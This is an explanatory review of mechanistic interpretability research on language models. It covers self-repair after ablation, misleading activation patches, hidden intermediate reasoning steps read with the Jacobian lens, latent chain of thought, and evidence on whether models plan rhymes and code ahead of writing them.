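Researchers compared how much ablating a head lowers the logit of the correct next token (the total effect) with how much the head's own output raises it (the direct effect). If a head contributes 0.5 but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up the other 0.3. The amount made up varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes the correct token's logit was higher after the ablation than before.

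Some of this compensation comes from rescaling rather than from a backup mechanism. Before making its prediction, a model divides the residual stream by a number proportional to the stream's size. Removing a head tends to shrink the stream, so the model divides by a smaller number and the remaining contributions become larger. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this may account for around 30% of self-repair. Other heads also change what they do. *Copy Suppression* (2023) examined a task in which GPT-2 must supply a name from earlier in the sentence. When researchers ablated the three heads that mainly copy the name, two later heads that normally lower its score accounted for 39% of the repair.

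A small drop in accuracy after an ablation doesn't show that a component is unimportant, because later components can compensate for its loss. To test for this, researchers can hold later components at their original outputs during the ablation and compare the result with an ordinary ablation. If they know which components act as backups, they can ablate those at the same time. Zero ablation needs special care because it can change the size of the residual stream more than other kinds of ablation do.

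### When a patch works through a dormant path

Patching can also make a component look important when it isn't. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, give an example with three hidden units. For an input $x$, the units have the values $(x, 0, x)$, and the output is

$$y = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2 \cdot h_2 + 1 \cdot h_3$$

The network copies its input to its output through $h_3$. The first unit varies with the input but doesn't affect the output. The second could affect the output but is always 0, so it is dormant.

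Suppose we now patch from an input of 5 into an input of 1, along the direction that mixes $h_1$ and $h_2$ equally. The two runs differ along this direction only because of $h_1$, but the patch spreads the change over both units. The hidden values go from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. A successful patch should produce this output, but $h_3$, which alone determines the output in a normal run, has not changed.

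Searches for directions are prone to this. One popular method, distributed alignment search, trains a direction until patching along it gives the desired answer, but the training doesn't distinguish a dormant path from the real one. Makelov and colleagues applied it to GPT-2 on sentences like "When Anna and Tom met, Tom gave a book to", where the answer is "Anna". They looked for a direction that encodes which name comes first. In one MLP layer, patching the direction they found reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%. After they removed the part of the direction that can't affect the output, patching reduced the preference by 13.5%. Patching the layer's entire activation slightly strengthened the preference. In the residual stream, by contrast, a direction found in the same way reversed the preference on average, and it still did so after they trimmed it similarly.

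Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to calling this an illusion. The MLP patch changed the model's answer only 4.2% of the time, which they regard as a failure to find anything. A patch can greatly reduce the model's preference in percentage terms without changing its answer. If a patch lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025, the preference for that name over the other falls by about half, but the model still chooses it. Makelov and colleagues defend the measure by arguing that several components often contribute to the same task, and that three that each shift the preference by half would together change the answer.

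The reply's best argument uses the three-unit network, where $h_3$ is plainly the real path. Trimming the part of the $h_3$ direction that can't affect the output weakens the patch, which then gives 1.8 instead of 5. So trimming alone can't distinguish a real path from a dormant one. But the null result from patching the whole MLP layer is still a good reason to doubt that the layer normally supplies the information. Wu and colleagues also found hardly any of the information in the MLP layers and much more in the residual stream.

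The practical advice is less controversial than the word "illusion". Researchers should patch the residual stream where they can, because all information at that position and depth passes through it. They should compare any direction with the whole component it belongs to. They should also test the direction on examples that were not used to find it. Wu and colleagues say that Makelov and colleagues did not do this in a second experiment, on factual recall.

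### When the patched state is unlike any natural one

The dormant path is one case of a wider problem. An intervention can put the model into a state that no real input would produce, even when every number in the patch comes from a real run. Grant and colleagues use the example of natural activations that fill a circle of radius 1 centered on the origin. Taking the first coordinate from the point (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle. They found that several common methods also move language models' activations away from natural ones, including patches based on average differences and reconstructions by sparse autoencoders.

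Many of the ways patched activations differ from natural ones are harmless because later layers ignore them. Others trigger computations that never happen in a normal run. One remedy is to add a penalty to the search for a direction, so that patched activations stay close to natural ones. In a model with 7 billion parameters, this reduced the differences without making the patches less accurate, but it doesn't specifically target the harmful ones.

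In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models to test whether researchers can identify the harmful cases. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so the models' ordinary answers did not change, but some interventions activated them and produced the expected answer through them. Disabling the pathways showed which successes depended on them.

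Measuring how far a patched activation lies from its nearest natural neighbours was almost useless for spotting these cases. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", it did worse than guessing, with an AUROC between 0.21 and 0.46. A better check keeps each later neuron within the range it shows in normal runs that end in the same answer, then measures how much of the patch's effect disappears. Its AUROC was 0.82 or more when the hidden pathway drove individual neurons outside their usual range. When each neuron stayed within its range and only their combination was unnatural, the AUROC fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models. Restricting combinations of neurons as well helped in most of those cases.

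In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on out-of-range activity. The exception was Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, where about 30% of successes on a grammar task relied on such activity when Liu and Chen barred their direction search from the directions most likely to carry the real signal. The danger seems greatest when an optimiser can use anything that produces the right answer, and much smaller for a simple swap between two real runs.

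## Does a model work out intermediate results before it writes anything?

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", without writing anything about Texas. If it identifies the state first, it must do so inside a forward pass. Lindsey and colleagues traced and then altered the computation behind this answer.

### The Dallas experiment

Individual neurons are hard to interpret because many of them respond to several unrelated things. The team therefore worked with a replacement model, using a method that Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues set out in *Circuit Tracing*. The method replaces Claude's MLPs with features, which are units that stay inactive on most text and often respond to one recognisable concept. The replacement model had 30 million features. It doesn't reproduce Claude exactly, so the method adds error terms that make up the difference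 on the prompt under study. The method also copies Claude's attention patterns and holds them fixed.

An attribution graph is a diagram of how the active features influence each other and the output. Each node is a feature or an error term, and each arrow shows how much one node adds to another. The team deleted the nodes that contributed little to the answer and grouped the remaining features by hand, after looking at the texts that activate them. The "Texas" group included a feature that responds to text about law and government in Texas.

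In the graph for this prompt, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, and "capital" features activate a group that promotes naming a capital. Both paths lead to features that promote "Austin". To check this in Claude itself, the team suppressed one group at a time. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but hardly affected the capital-naming group, and Claude named the capitals of other states. When the team suppressed the capital-naming group, Claude's answer was no longer a capital.

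They then suppressed the "Texas" features and activated the "California" features, which they had found by running the same prompt with "Oakland". Claude answered "Sacramento". Similar swaps worked with other places, although the features for some places that weren't US states had to be activated more strongly.

The graph also had arrows running directly from "Dallas" to "Austin", the shortcut mentioned earlier. The swap shows that the state can determine Claude's answer, but not how much each route normally contributes, because the experimenters chose the strength of the intervention.

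The "California" features, like any patch from the Oakland prompt, may also have carried the answer "Sacramento". In *Does the Workspace Do the Work?*, He and Wu (2026) built a test for this problem. In their example, one part of a network stores who holds each object and another stores where each person is. Jeff has the football and is in the room, while Bill is in the hospital. The experimenters insert a message from a different story, in which Bill has the football and is in the kitchen. When asked where the football is, the network should answer "kitchen" if the message contains a finished answer, but "hospital" if it contains only "Bill" and the receiving part looks up where Bill is.

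In experiments by He and Wu, one network passed on finished answers and another combined the message with its own stored facts. The two differed only in their training data, and accuracy, ablation and ordinary patching gave the same results for both. These were small, purpose-built networks, so the findings don't show that the Dallas swap worked by carrying over "Sacramento".

Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of prompts, and even there it captured only a small fraction of the mechanisms. Nobody can interpret the error terms, and because the method fixes the attention patterns, it can't explain why an attention head moved information from "Dallas" to the end of the sentence.

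### Reading an activation as a list of words

In July 2026, Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026), which introduces the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. This method doesn't require a new graph for every prompt. It translates an activation into a ranked list of words that the activation tends to make the model say, immediately or later.

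Suppose someone slightly changes one number in an activation at layer $\ell$. The final layer's activations will change too, both at that token and at later ones. The Jacobian is a grid that records how much each final number changes for a small change in each number at layer $\ell$. The team computed it on a thousand prompts of ordinary text and took the average:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{\text{prompt},\,t,\,t' \ge t}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

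Here $t$ is the position of the change, $t'$ is the position where its effect appears, and $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over prompts and positions. To read an activation $h_\ell$, they compute

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

The rescaling ("norm") and the grid $W_U$ are the model's last steps, which normally turn the final activation into a score for every token. An older method, the logit lens, applies these steps without $J_\ell$. It works less well in earlier layers, where the model stores information in a different form. *J-Space* (2026), a tutorial, compares the two methods on a prompt about the animal that spins webs, using Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model with 34 layers. The J-lens ranks "spiders" first in layers 22 to 24, while "spider" shows up in the logit lens only after layer 26.

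The J-lens needs no labelled examples, so it can't memorise city-state pairs as a probe can. But Barez and colleagues note that it works mainly with single tokens, so it can miss a concept that takes several tokens to name. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, it gives meaningful words only from about 38% to 92% of the way through the layers. Before that, either the model has no such concepts yet or the lens can't find them. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) finds that in open models the lens is biased towards information that persists across tokens, which suggests that it could miss a result the model uses immediately and then discards. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) divides the words the lens finds into predictions of text that is about to appear and more abstract concepts.

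The lens gives each token a direction in the space of activations. The *J-space* is the set of all activations you can get by adding a few of these directions, usually no more than 25, with positive weights. The part of Claude's activations that lies in the J-space accounts for at most 10% of their variation.

### Swapping one intermediate result for another

Gurnee and colleagues tested whether Claude uses these words with prompts such as "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. They then exchanged the amounts of "spider" and "ant" in the activation:

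$$h' = h + V\big(\sigma(c) - c\big), \qquad c = V^{+}h$$

The two columns of $V$ are the directions for "spider" and "ant", and $V^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $V$. Multiplying the activation by $V^{+}$ gives the amount of each direction it contains, and $\sigma$ swaps the two amounts. The rest of the activation stays the same. After this swap, Claude Sonnet 4.5's answer changed from "8" to "6".

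The team repeated this on 50 two-step questions, picking each replacement at random from the same category. The answer that fitted the replacement became the model's first choice in 54% of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The failures are hard to interpret because the model may have used a shortcut, or the lens may have captured only part of the concept.

If the "ant" direction also contained some of the answer "6", swapping the animals and swapping the numbers directly should start to work at the same depth. But in the successful cases, swapping the intermediate result took effect about 17% earlier in the layers than swapping the answer. Another experiment replaced "France" with "China", and the same swap produced "Beijing" when the question was about the capital, "Chinese" for the language and "Asia" for the continent. A direction that carried one finished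 answer couldn't do this, so the result helps with the ambiguity that He and Wu identified. Across 16 kinds of question, though, swaps worked in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength. They worked best for countries and poorly for number words.

The team also built a probe for each intermediate result without using the lens. They averaged the activations from prompts that implied an intermediate, such as China, and subtracted the average over all the intermediates. The J-space part of these probes typically explained only 10–15% of their variance, but swapping that part alone changed the answer as intended on 61% of 90 prompts. Swapping the rest worked on 28%, which fell to 6% when the researchers stopped the change from spreading into the J-space. So most of what a probe picks up about an intermediate result may have little to do with how the model uses it.

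There is also evidence of longer hidden calculations. When Opus 4.5 was given "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", the lens ranked 21, then 42, then 49 highest in successive layers. In patching experiments, these values affected the answer at the corresponding layers.

Whether Claude uses a word that the lens can read from its activations also depends on the task. The researchers gave Claude passages in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the activations. Claude then named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, but it still wrote in Spanish when asked to continue the passage. The lens showed "Spanish" about equally often in both tasks.

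### What the model can do without the J-space

Next, the team removed the ten most active J-lens directions at each token over a range of layers. They kept the directions for the ten words the model was most likely to write next, to avoid deleting the answer itself. When they used the widest range of layers, Sonnet 4.5's accuracy on two-step questions fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. The same intervention changed far fewer of its predictions on ordinary text.

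Among other tasks, Sonnet 4.5 did about as well as before at judging sentiment and grammar, finding answers in a passage, and answering multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. But it fell well below an intact Haiku 4.5 at translation, summarising, analogies, writing sonnets and TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, so the results don't divide neatly into reasoning and everything else. Anthropic's summary for general readers lists "recalling simple facts" among the things that don't involve the J-space, which is hard to reconcile with the drop on TriviaQA. Trivia may have suffered more than multiple choice because the model has to produce the answer, often from an indirect description, rather than recognise it.

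On school mathematics problems, the intervention did much less damage when Claude wrote out its steps than when it had to answer the same problems immediately. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the written steps hold results that the model would otherwise have to keep in the J-space.

### What outside researchers found

Anthropic invited outside experts to respond to the paper, and published their views as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). Much of the commentary concerns the paper's comparison to global workspace theory, which holds that information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many specialised processes at once. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the theory, see close parallels with the J-space but also large differences, such as the lack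 of a body and of lasting memories of events. The swaps can show that Claude uses an intermediate result whether or not the comparison holds or anything in Claude is conscious.

Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, is persuaded that models keep intermediate results in some kind of working memory, and that the J-lens gives approximate access to it. But Nanda also describes how a model could answer some two-step questions without taking two steps. Given "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is", a model could combine a general "French" direction with a "capital city" direction and get Paris, without first working out France. If so, swapping France for another country should work no better than swapping Paris for another city at any depth in the model. Nanda thinks the Claude results count against this explanation, because swapping the intermediate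 result worked earlier in the model than swapping the answer.

Nanda and two junior researchers repeated the experiments on Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 27B and got a different result. Swapping the intermediate had some effect on two-step recall, but swapping the answer worked better throughout. Nanda attributes this to the questions Qwen could answer, which were too easy and used closely linked pairs such as France and Paris. The arithmetic result didn't replicate either, possibly because of a mistake in the experiment or because Qwen is a weaker model. Other findings did replicate, including some on multilingual prompts. The evidence that two-step recall goes through the intermediate result is therefore considerably stronger for Claude than for Qwen.

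### Where hidden steps fail

A model can state that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin, yet fail to combine the two facts. *Hopping Too Late*, a 2024 paper by Biran and colleagues, attributes this failure to the timing problem described earlier, in which the model finishes the first step too late to complete the second.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, give a more detailed explanation. They trained an eight-layer model from scratch on invented facts, so they knew exactly what its training data contained. The model learned every fact individually, but its training data combined only some of them into two-step questions. It later answered new combinations of those facts perfectly, and made some progress when only the second fact came from that group. Whenever the second fact came from outside that group, the model stayed close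 to chance, however long training went on.

In all these cases, the lower layers did find the intermediate result, and the failure occurred in the upper layers. When the model answers a single-fact question, its lower layers retrieve the answer and the upper layers only have to turn it into the right output. A two-step question requires the upper layers to look up the second fact themselves, and they had learned to do so only for facts that served as second steps in training. Zhang and colleagues then changed the design so that activations passed through the same layers twice. The model could now use the same layers for both steps, and it generalised to every kind of combination. This fits the earlier success of feeding late results back into lower layers.

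Models acquire the ability only slowly from general training on large amounts of text. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested models with up to 8 billion parameters, trained on up to a trillion tokens, on birth-year questions that required first identifying another person. Most models scored close to random guessing, although they were nearly perfect on the one-step version. Only the 8-billion-parameter transformers (the standard design for language models) reached about 50%, and adding 500 tokens of unrelated text removed most of their advantage over guessing. Sonnet 4.5's nearly perfect score on Anthropic's two-step questions suggests that larger models do much better, at least on familiar facts.

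### Models that reason in vectors instead of words

Some experimental models do extra computation before answering without writing text. They produce a series of activation vectors, feeding each one back in as the next input, and then answer. Researchers call this latent chain of thought. One such method, CODI, trains a model both to write out its steps and to answer after a fixed number of these vectors. It also trains the model's internal state just before the answer to match in both cases.

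Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, trained a small CODI model with three layers and six vectors on a chain of calculations:

$$s_1 = x_1, \qquad s_t = s_{t-1}x_t + 1 \pmod{50}$$

For the inputs 3, 4 and 5, the intermediate result is 3 × 4 + 1 = 13. The next step gives 13 × 5 + 1 = 66, and subtracting 50 leaves 16. On two-step problems like this one, the logit lens and probes could recover the intermediate result from all six vectors. The last input bypassed these vectors and went directly to the position where the model writes the answer.

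Liang and Pan then corrupted the second input and patched in activations from a correct run. Patching the first vector restored about 80% of the answers, and patching the second in the earlier layers restored about 70%. Patching the later vectors restored none, although the intermediate result could still be read from them.

With three steps, the model formed both intermediate results. With four to 31 steps, only the last one or two were readable. The arithmetic helps explain why. Multiplying by 10 and keeping the remainder after division by 50 leaves only five possible results, so many different sequences of earlier steps lead to the same intermediate result. Of the 49 possible multipliers, 29 turn different numbers into the same result. A model can therefore often get the answer from the last few inputs and a rough summary of the earlier ones. With a prime number such as 41 in place of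 50, no multiplier does this. The model's accuracy dropped sharply in that case, and even the last intermediate result stopped being readable.

Some of the steps that the probes couldn't read may still be present. Patching the vectors repaired some of the damage from spoiling earlier inputs, so the vectors did carry information from those inputs, perhaps in a form that the probes couldn't read. But when Liang and Pan varied the number of vectors from 1 to 20 on 31-step problems, the model still didn't lay out the full chain, and extra vectors didn't reliably make more of the intermediate results appear.

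## Does a model choose a goal and shape its text to reach it?

An intermediate result such as "Texas" helps a model find its answer. A goal must also shape the text that leads up to it. Someone writing the second line of a rhyming couplet might pick the rhyme first and write a line that leads to it, or might write freely and look for a rhyme at the end. Both methods can produce the same couplet, so researchers look for the rhyme in the model's activations before the model writes the line, change the rhyme there, and see how that affects the line.

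### Two conditions for planning

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, set two conditions for saying that a model plans. Its activations must contain a representation of a word or concept that:

1. causes the model to produce that word later, and not just as the next token (*forward planning*);
2. causes the model to write earlier text that prepares for it (*backward planning*).

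A probe's ability to predict future words isn't enough to show that a model plans. Suppose a model always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict many of the later numbers, but the model doesn't need to plan, since it can get each number from the one before.

A model completing "The capital of Texas" may already represent "Austin" at the word "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" two words later. But the model would write "is" next whatever the capital was, so "Austin" has not shaped the text in between, and the example fails the second condition.

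Hanna and Ameisen also repeated a kind of experiment whose results earlier researchers had taken as evidence of planning. They asked models to continue a story with a sentence that introduces a new animal, and trained probes on the last token of the prompt to predict the animal. The probes did fairly well on several models. The team then replaced all the activations at that token with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. The models switched to that animal less than 10% of the time. Other tokens may also have carried the information, but the sentences show little sign that the models were preparing for a particular animal. For example, one model wrote about "a small, curious fox", but those adjectives would suit many other animals.

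In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) measured mutual information instead of using probes. Mutual information is how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. When a task required looking further ahead, the model's states before it answered shared more information with later tokens. This is still evidence only that the information is present, and it doesn't show that the model uses it.

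### A rhyme chosen at the line break

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked for a rhyming couplet. It wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The attribution graph showed features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line. The researchers had expected the model to choose a rhyme only when it reached the end of the line.

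When the team suppressed the "rabbit" features at that token, Claude tended to end the line with "habit" instead. They could also make it end with "green" by activating a feature from another poem. The same intervention at any other token had no effect.

The planned word also affected the words before it. In the graph for the word "like", the "rabbit" features promoted features for comparisons. Suppressing "rabbit" changed this part of the line to suit "habit". In another poem, about boxes of books, Claude normally ended the second line with "a bibliophile's might". With "green" activated, it wrote "Shelves lined with stories, vibrant and green".

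The team activated "rabbit" or "green" in 25 randomly chosen poems, and Claude ended the line with the chosen word 70% of the time. That figure measures only forward planning. The evidence for backward planning comes from individual examples, which are persuasive but don't show how often it happens. The team also found features for planned words in only about half the poems they studied, either because Claude doesn't always plan or because their method misses some of the features.

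### Choosing "an" before "accountant"

Backward planning is easier to measure when only one earlier word depends on the goal. Hanna and Ameisen tested Qwen-3 models on 458 descriptions of professions and objects, using prompts like "Someone who handles financial records is". If the model is going to write "accountant", it should write "an" first.

All the models usually chose "a" when it was correct. The models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters also chose "a" whenever "an" was correct. The 4- and 8-billion-parameter models got some of the "an" cases right, and the 14-billion-parameter model got more than 80% of them. The smaller models may have found the later word and still chosen the wrong article. In a similar task about how many animals were left, they worked out the right number but wrote "there are 1 dog".

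The models' activations contained features for the planned word, such as "accountant", when they had to choose the article. When the team set these features to zero in cases a model had got right, "an" became less likely. When they multiplied the features by five in cases it had got wrong, "an" became much more likely. Boosting randomly chosen features didn't help. None of this made much difference when the correct article was "a", probably because "a" is the default and the model needs the plan only to override it.

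The "accountant" features might resemble the model's output direction for "an", which would raise the score of "an" without any planning. To check, Hanna and Ameisen repeated the intervention while holding all the other features fixed. Most of the effect disappeared, so the planned word must act largely through other features, including ones that promote a particular article. The model might also treat "an accountant" as a single unit. They reply that the same mechanism appears in "there is 1 dog left", where that explanation is much less plausible.

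Another explanation for the choice of verb is that a model might choose "is" or "are" without working out the number, and the verb might then determine the number. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) considered this in *What's the Plan?*. They asked Gemma3 27B how many keys are left if there were 7 and 4 were lost, and had it continue from "Now there". Normally it wrote "are 3". When they steered its activations at the question mark towards the answer "1", it wrote "is" 93% of the time and "1" 58% of the time. When they added "is" to the prompt without steering, it never wrote "1", so the steering must have changed more than the verb. But the effect was unusually large for this prompt. On average, steering changed the number in at most 9% of cases.

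### Do smaller models prepare for a rhyme?

Choosing an article requires looking only one word ahead. To test planning over a whole line, Hanna and Ameisen had the Qwen-3 models complete 985 couplets on 43 topics. The 14-billion-parameter model rhymed exactly about 60% of the time and at least matched the vowel about 80% of the time, while smaller models did worse.

The larger models mostly seemed to begin the second line without a plan. Near the end of that line, features that detect an approaching line ending became active. These caused attention heads to copy the rhyme sound from the end of the first line, and the model then chose a word with that sound.

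To test for forward planning, the team intervened at the end of the first line, suppressing the features for the original rhyme sound and boosting those for a different one. The 8- and 14-billion-parameter models switched to the new rhyme up to about 40% of the time.

To test for backward planning, they compared the second line written during this intervention with the original second line. They removed the last word from both and had the model fill it in, while still steering it towards the new rhyme. If the steered line had been written to lead up to the new rhyme, the model should have found that rhyme more often when completing the steered line than the original. It found the rhyme about equally often with either line. In the larger models, the intervention had changed the words before the last one, but apparently not in a way that made the new rhyme easier to reach.

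The models showed signs of planning over shorter distances. In a few couplets, a feature for "night" was already active when the 14-billion-parameter model wrote "in the night". The team boosted features like this while models continued ordinary children's stories. In one case, "She saw a cat and started to follow it" became "She saw a cat in the night". But even with the largest model, only about 10% of attempts produced a coherent sentence that contained the chosen word and adapted to it.

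Maar and colleagues reached a more positive conclusion. They tested 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families. They steered each model at a single token towards a new rhyme sound, using the difference between its average activations for the original sound and the new one. For example, Gemma2 9B normally followed a line ending in "a bird's wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". Steered towards words that rhyme with "night", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

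Their test for backward planning removed the first line and the last word of the second, then had the model supply the missing word. Without the first line, the model has no rhyme to match. If it still completes "Soaring above bathed in a golden" with "light", the words before the gap favour that ending. In every model, the words supplied for unsteered lines matched the first line's rhyme more often than chance. Those supplied for steered lines matched the new rhyme at a similar rate.

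The choice of models can't fully explain why the two teams disagree, because both tested Qwen-3. Their different tests probably matter more. Hanna and Ameisen kept steering the model while it filled in the last word, so it could produce the new rhyme whatever the earlier words were. Maar and colleagues removed both the steering and the first line, so only the words of the second line could help the model produce the rhyme. Their test is therefore more sensitive to whether the model prepares for the rhyme in those earlier words. A shared topic could explain some of the unsteered result, since a line about darkness may lead to "night" without any plan. It explains less of the steered result, because the first line stays the same while the target rhyme changes.

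But their evidence that models choose a goal in advance is weaker. In most of the models, steering worked well only at the last word of the first line, usually in the lower layers. Steering there is close to changing the word that the model has to rhyme with, so it shows that the rhyme sound influences the second line, but not that the model has already picked a word. Steering Gemma2 9B towards a specific word, "light" or "night", changed that word's probability by at most 20 percentage points. For Gemma3 27B, the change was up to 50 points. These models may often aim for a sound without choosing the exact word in advance.

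### Where a model keeps the rhyme

A model could look back at the last word of the first line whenever it needs the rhyme, or it could copy the rhyme to the line break and read it from there, as Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) tested which of these happens in 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families.

They first trained linear probes on 1,000 couplets and tested them on another 200. From a single activation, each probe predicted the last word of the second line. In ordinary text, probes predicted the word eight tokens ahead no better than guessing from word frequencies. In the couplets, where the rhyme came an average of eight tokens after the line break, the probes did much better.

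If a model gathers information about the rhyme at the line break, a probe should predict the rhyme more accurately there than at the first word of the second line. It did in the largest model of each family. In Gemma-3, the gap in accuracy grew from 0.11 for the 1-billion-parameter model to 0.38 for the 27-billion-parameter model. In the Qwen and Llama models with up to 8 billion parameters, the gap was not clearly different from zero.

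The probes suggested that the largest models in all three families work alike, but patching suggested that they differ. Ma and Rui took pairs of first lines that differed only in their last word, such as "fright" in one and "fear" in the other. They copied an activation from the "fear" run into the "fright" run and counted how often the second line then rhymed with "fear". In one successful case, they patched the activation at the last word of the first line, and the model wrote "and hoped that someone would appear".

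They also patched all the layers at once, so later layers could not restore the original rhyme at the patched token. Each percentage below is based on 100 completions.

| Model | New rhyme after patching the last word | New rhyme after patching the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Patching the line break had a substantial effect only in Gemma-3-27B. In the other 13 models, it produced the new rhyme at most 7% of the time. Llama-3.1-70B is much larger than Gemma-3-27B, so size alone doesn't explain the difference.

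Patching one layer at a time showed at which layers the information moves. In Gemma-3-27B, patching the last word worked in the early layers but lost most of its effect around layer 30 of 62. Patching the line break started to work at about the same depth. Its effect peaked at layer 33, where the model produced the new rhyme 63% of the time (95% confidence interval: 48% to 78%).

Ma and Rui traced this transfer to five attention heads in layers 28 and 30. Patching any single head did nothing, so they ranked the heads by how strongly each one attends from the line break to the last word, and patched the top ones together. Patching the top three had almost no effect, but patching the top five produced the new rhyme 46% of the time.

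These heads could also have been carrying information from other tokens, so the team did a stricter test. They ran the "fright" line with only the last word's activation replaced and recorded the five heads' outputs at the line break. They then inserted only those outputs into a normal "fright" run. This produced the new rhyme 57% of the time, about 90% of the effect of patching the whole activation at the best layer. Random sets of heads had no effect.

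The main weakness is that the patching used only five pairs of lines. At layer 33, the rate varied from 0.40 to 0.90 between pairs. But Ma and Rui found the same difference between the three largest models when they steered with averages from ten rhyme sounds. Maar and colleagues independently found that line-break steering works well in Gemma3 27B, and also in Gemma2 9B, which Ma and Rui didn't test.

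Gemma3 27B still rhymed well, though, when Maar and colleagues prevented later tokens from attending to the line break. It also rhymed when they blocked only the last word of the first line, but it failed when they blocked both. The line break therefore seems to be one of two places from which the model can get the rhyme.

### How the definition changes the verdict

Whether a study finds planning can depend on the position it tests. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, 2026) originally reported that the Claude result held in two small models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. In one test, Gemma had to supply the last word of a four-line poem. Jacopin suppressed features for the expected rhyme and activated one for "around" at the final token of the prompt, which raised the probability of "around" from about one in 20 million to 46%. But "around" would be the next word, so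 this doesn't meet the first condition for planning. In a July 2026 correction, Jacopin says that the line break has no causal effect in these models.

The studies also require different kinds of evidence.

| Study | What has to happen | Result for rhymes |
|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | Changing a word's features at the line break changes the ending and the words before it | Claude 3.5 Haiku plans in some poems |
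| Hanna and Ameisen | Changing the rhyme features changes the ending, and the new line makes that ending easier to reach | Larger Qwen-3 models plan forward, with little backward planning |
| Maar and colleagues | Steering at the last word or the line break changes the ending, and the second line alone favours that ending | All 23 models plan, the smaller ones more weakly |
| Ma and Rui | Patching the line break changes the ending | Only Gemma-3-27B, of 14 models, has a planning site there |

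Qwen3-14B appears in three of these studies. It plans by Maar and colleagues' standard, plans mostly forward by Hanna and Ameisen's, and shows no planning site at the line break by Ma and Rui's. These findings are compatible because the model can keep attending to the word it must rhyme with, and this can influence its choice of words along the way, even if it stores no rhyme at the line break. Ma and Rui's test counts only the rhyme at the end, so it doesn't address backward planning. Even for Gemma-3-27B, it doesn't show that the words in between prepare for the rhyme.

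The Claude experiment is still the best evidence on whether models have goals in the stricter sense, meaning that they select something in advance and then write towards it. It is also the hardest to check, because researchers outside Anthropic can't inspect the model.

### From single words to subgoals

The goals in these experiments are single words, numbers or rhyme sounds. Solving a mathematics problem or writing a program often requires a subgoal that organises a series of steps, such as sorting a list before using it. Reasoning models sometimes write out such plans, but a written plan may not guide the text that follows.

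Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, looked for unwritten plans in code. They searched Gemma-2-2B for features that point to a token the model has not yet written. They counted a case as planning only if suppressing such a feature changed the next token, changed at least one token between that and the target, and removed the target from the output. By this standard, the model improvised when given Claude's carrot poem. It wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", and its features for "habit" mattered only just before that word.

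The team then tested the model on 60 short programming tasks that it could solve. They found planning in 13 and improvisation in 11, and could not classify the other 36. In one task, the model had to arrange a list of digits into the largest possible number, and its solution began by sorting them. A feature for "sort" was already active just before the model wrote `digits`. When the team suppressed this feature, the model started its program differently, never sorted the digits, and failed the tests.

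Sorting is a step in the solution, so this comes closer to a subgoal than a rhyme does. But "sort" comes almost immediately after `digits`, and the target is still one token. In another task, the target was the "2" in a formula containing $n+2$. Suppressing the feature for that "2" made the model switch from the formula to an incorrect method. This shows that a small target can affect a much longer passage, but not that the feature represents the whole method. A stronger test would replace the feature for one method with the feature for another and check whether the model writes the corresponding program.

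The team also tested the base model, before its training to follow instructions. It solved all 11 improvisation tasks but only 7 of the 13 planning tasks. On the formula task, its activations contained both the correct target, "2", and a competing one, a minus sign, and it produced a wrong formula. When the team suppressed the minus sign, the model produced the correct formula. So having a plan doesn't ensure a correct answer, and some of the benefit of later training may come from selecting better targets.

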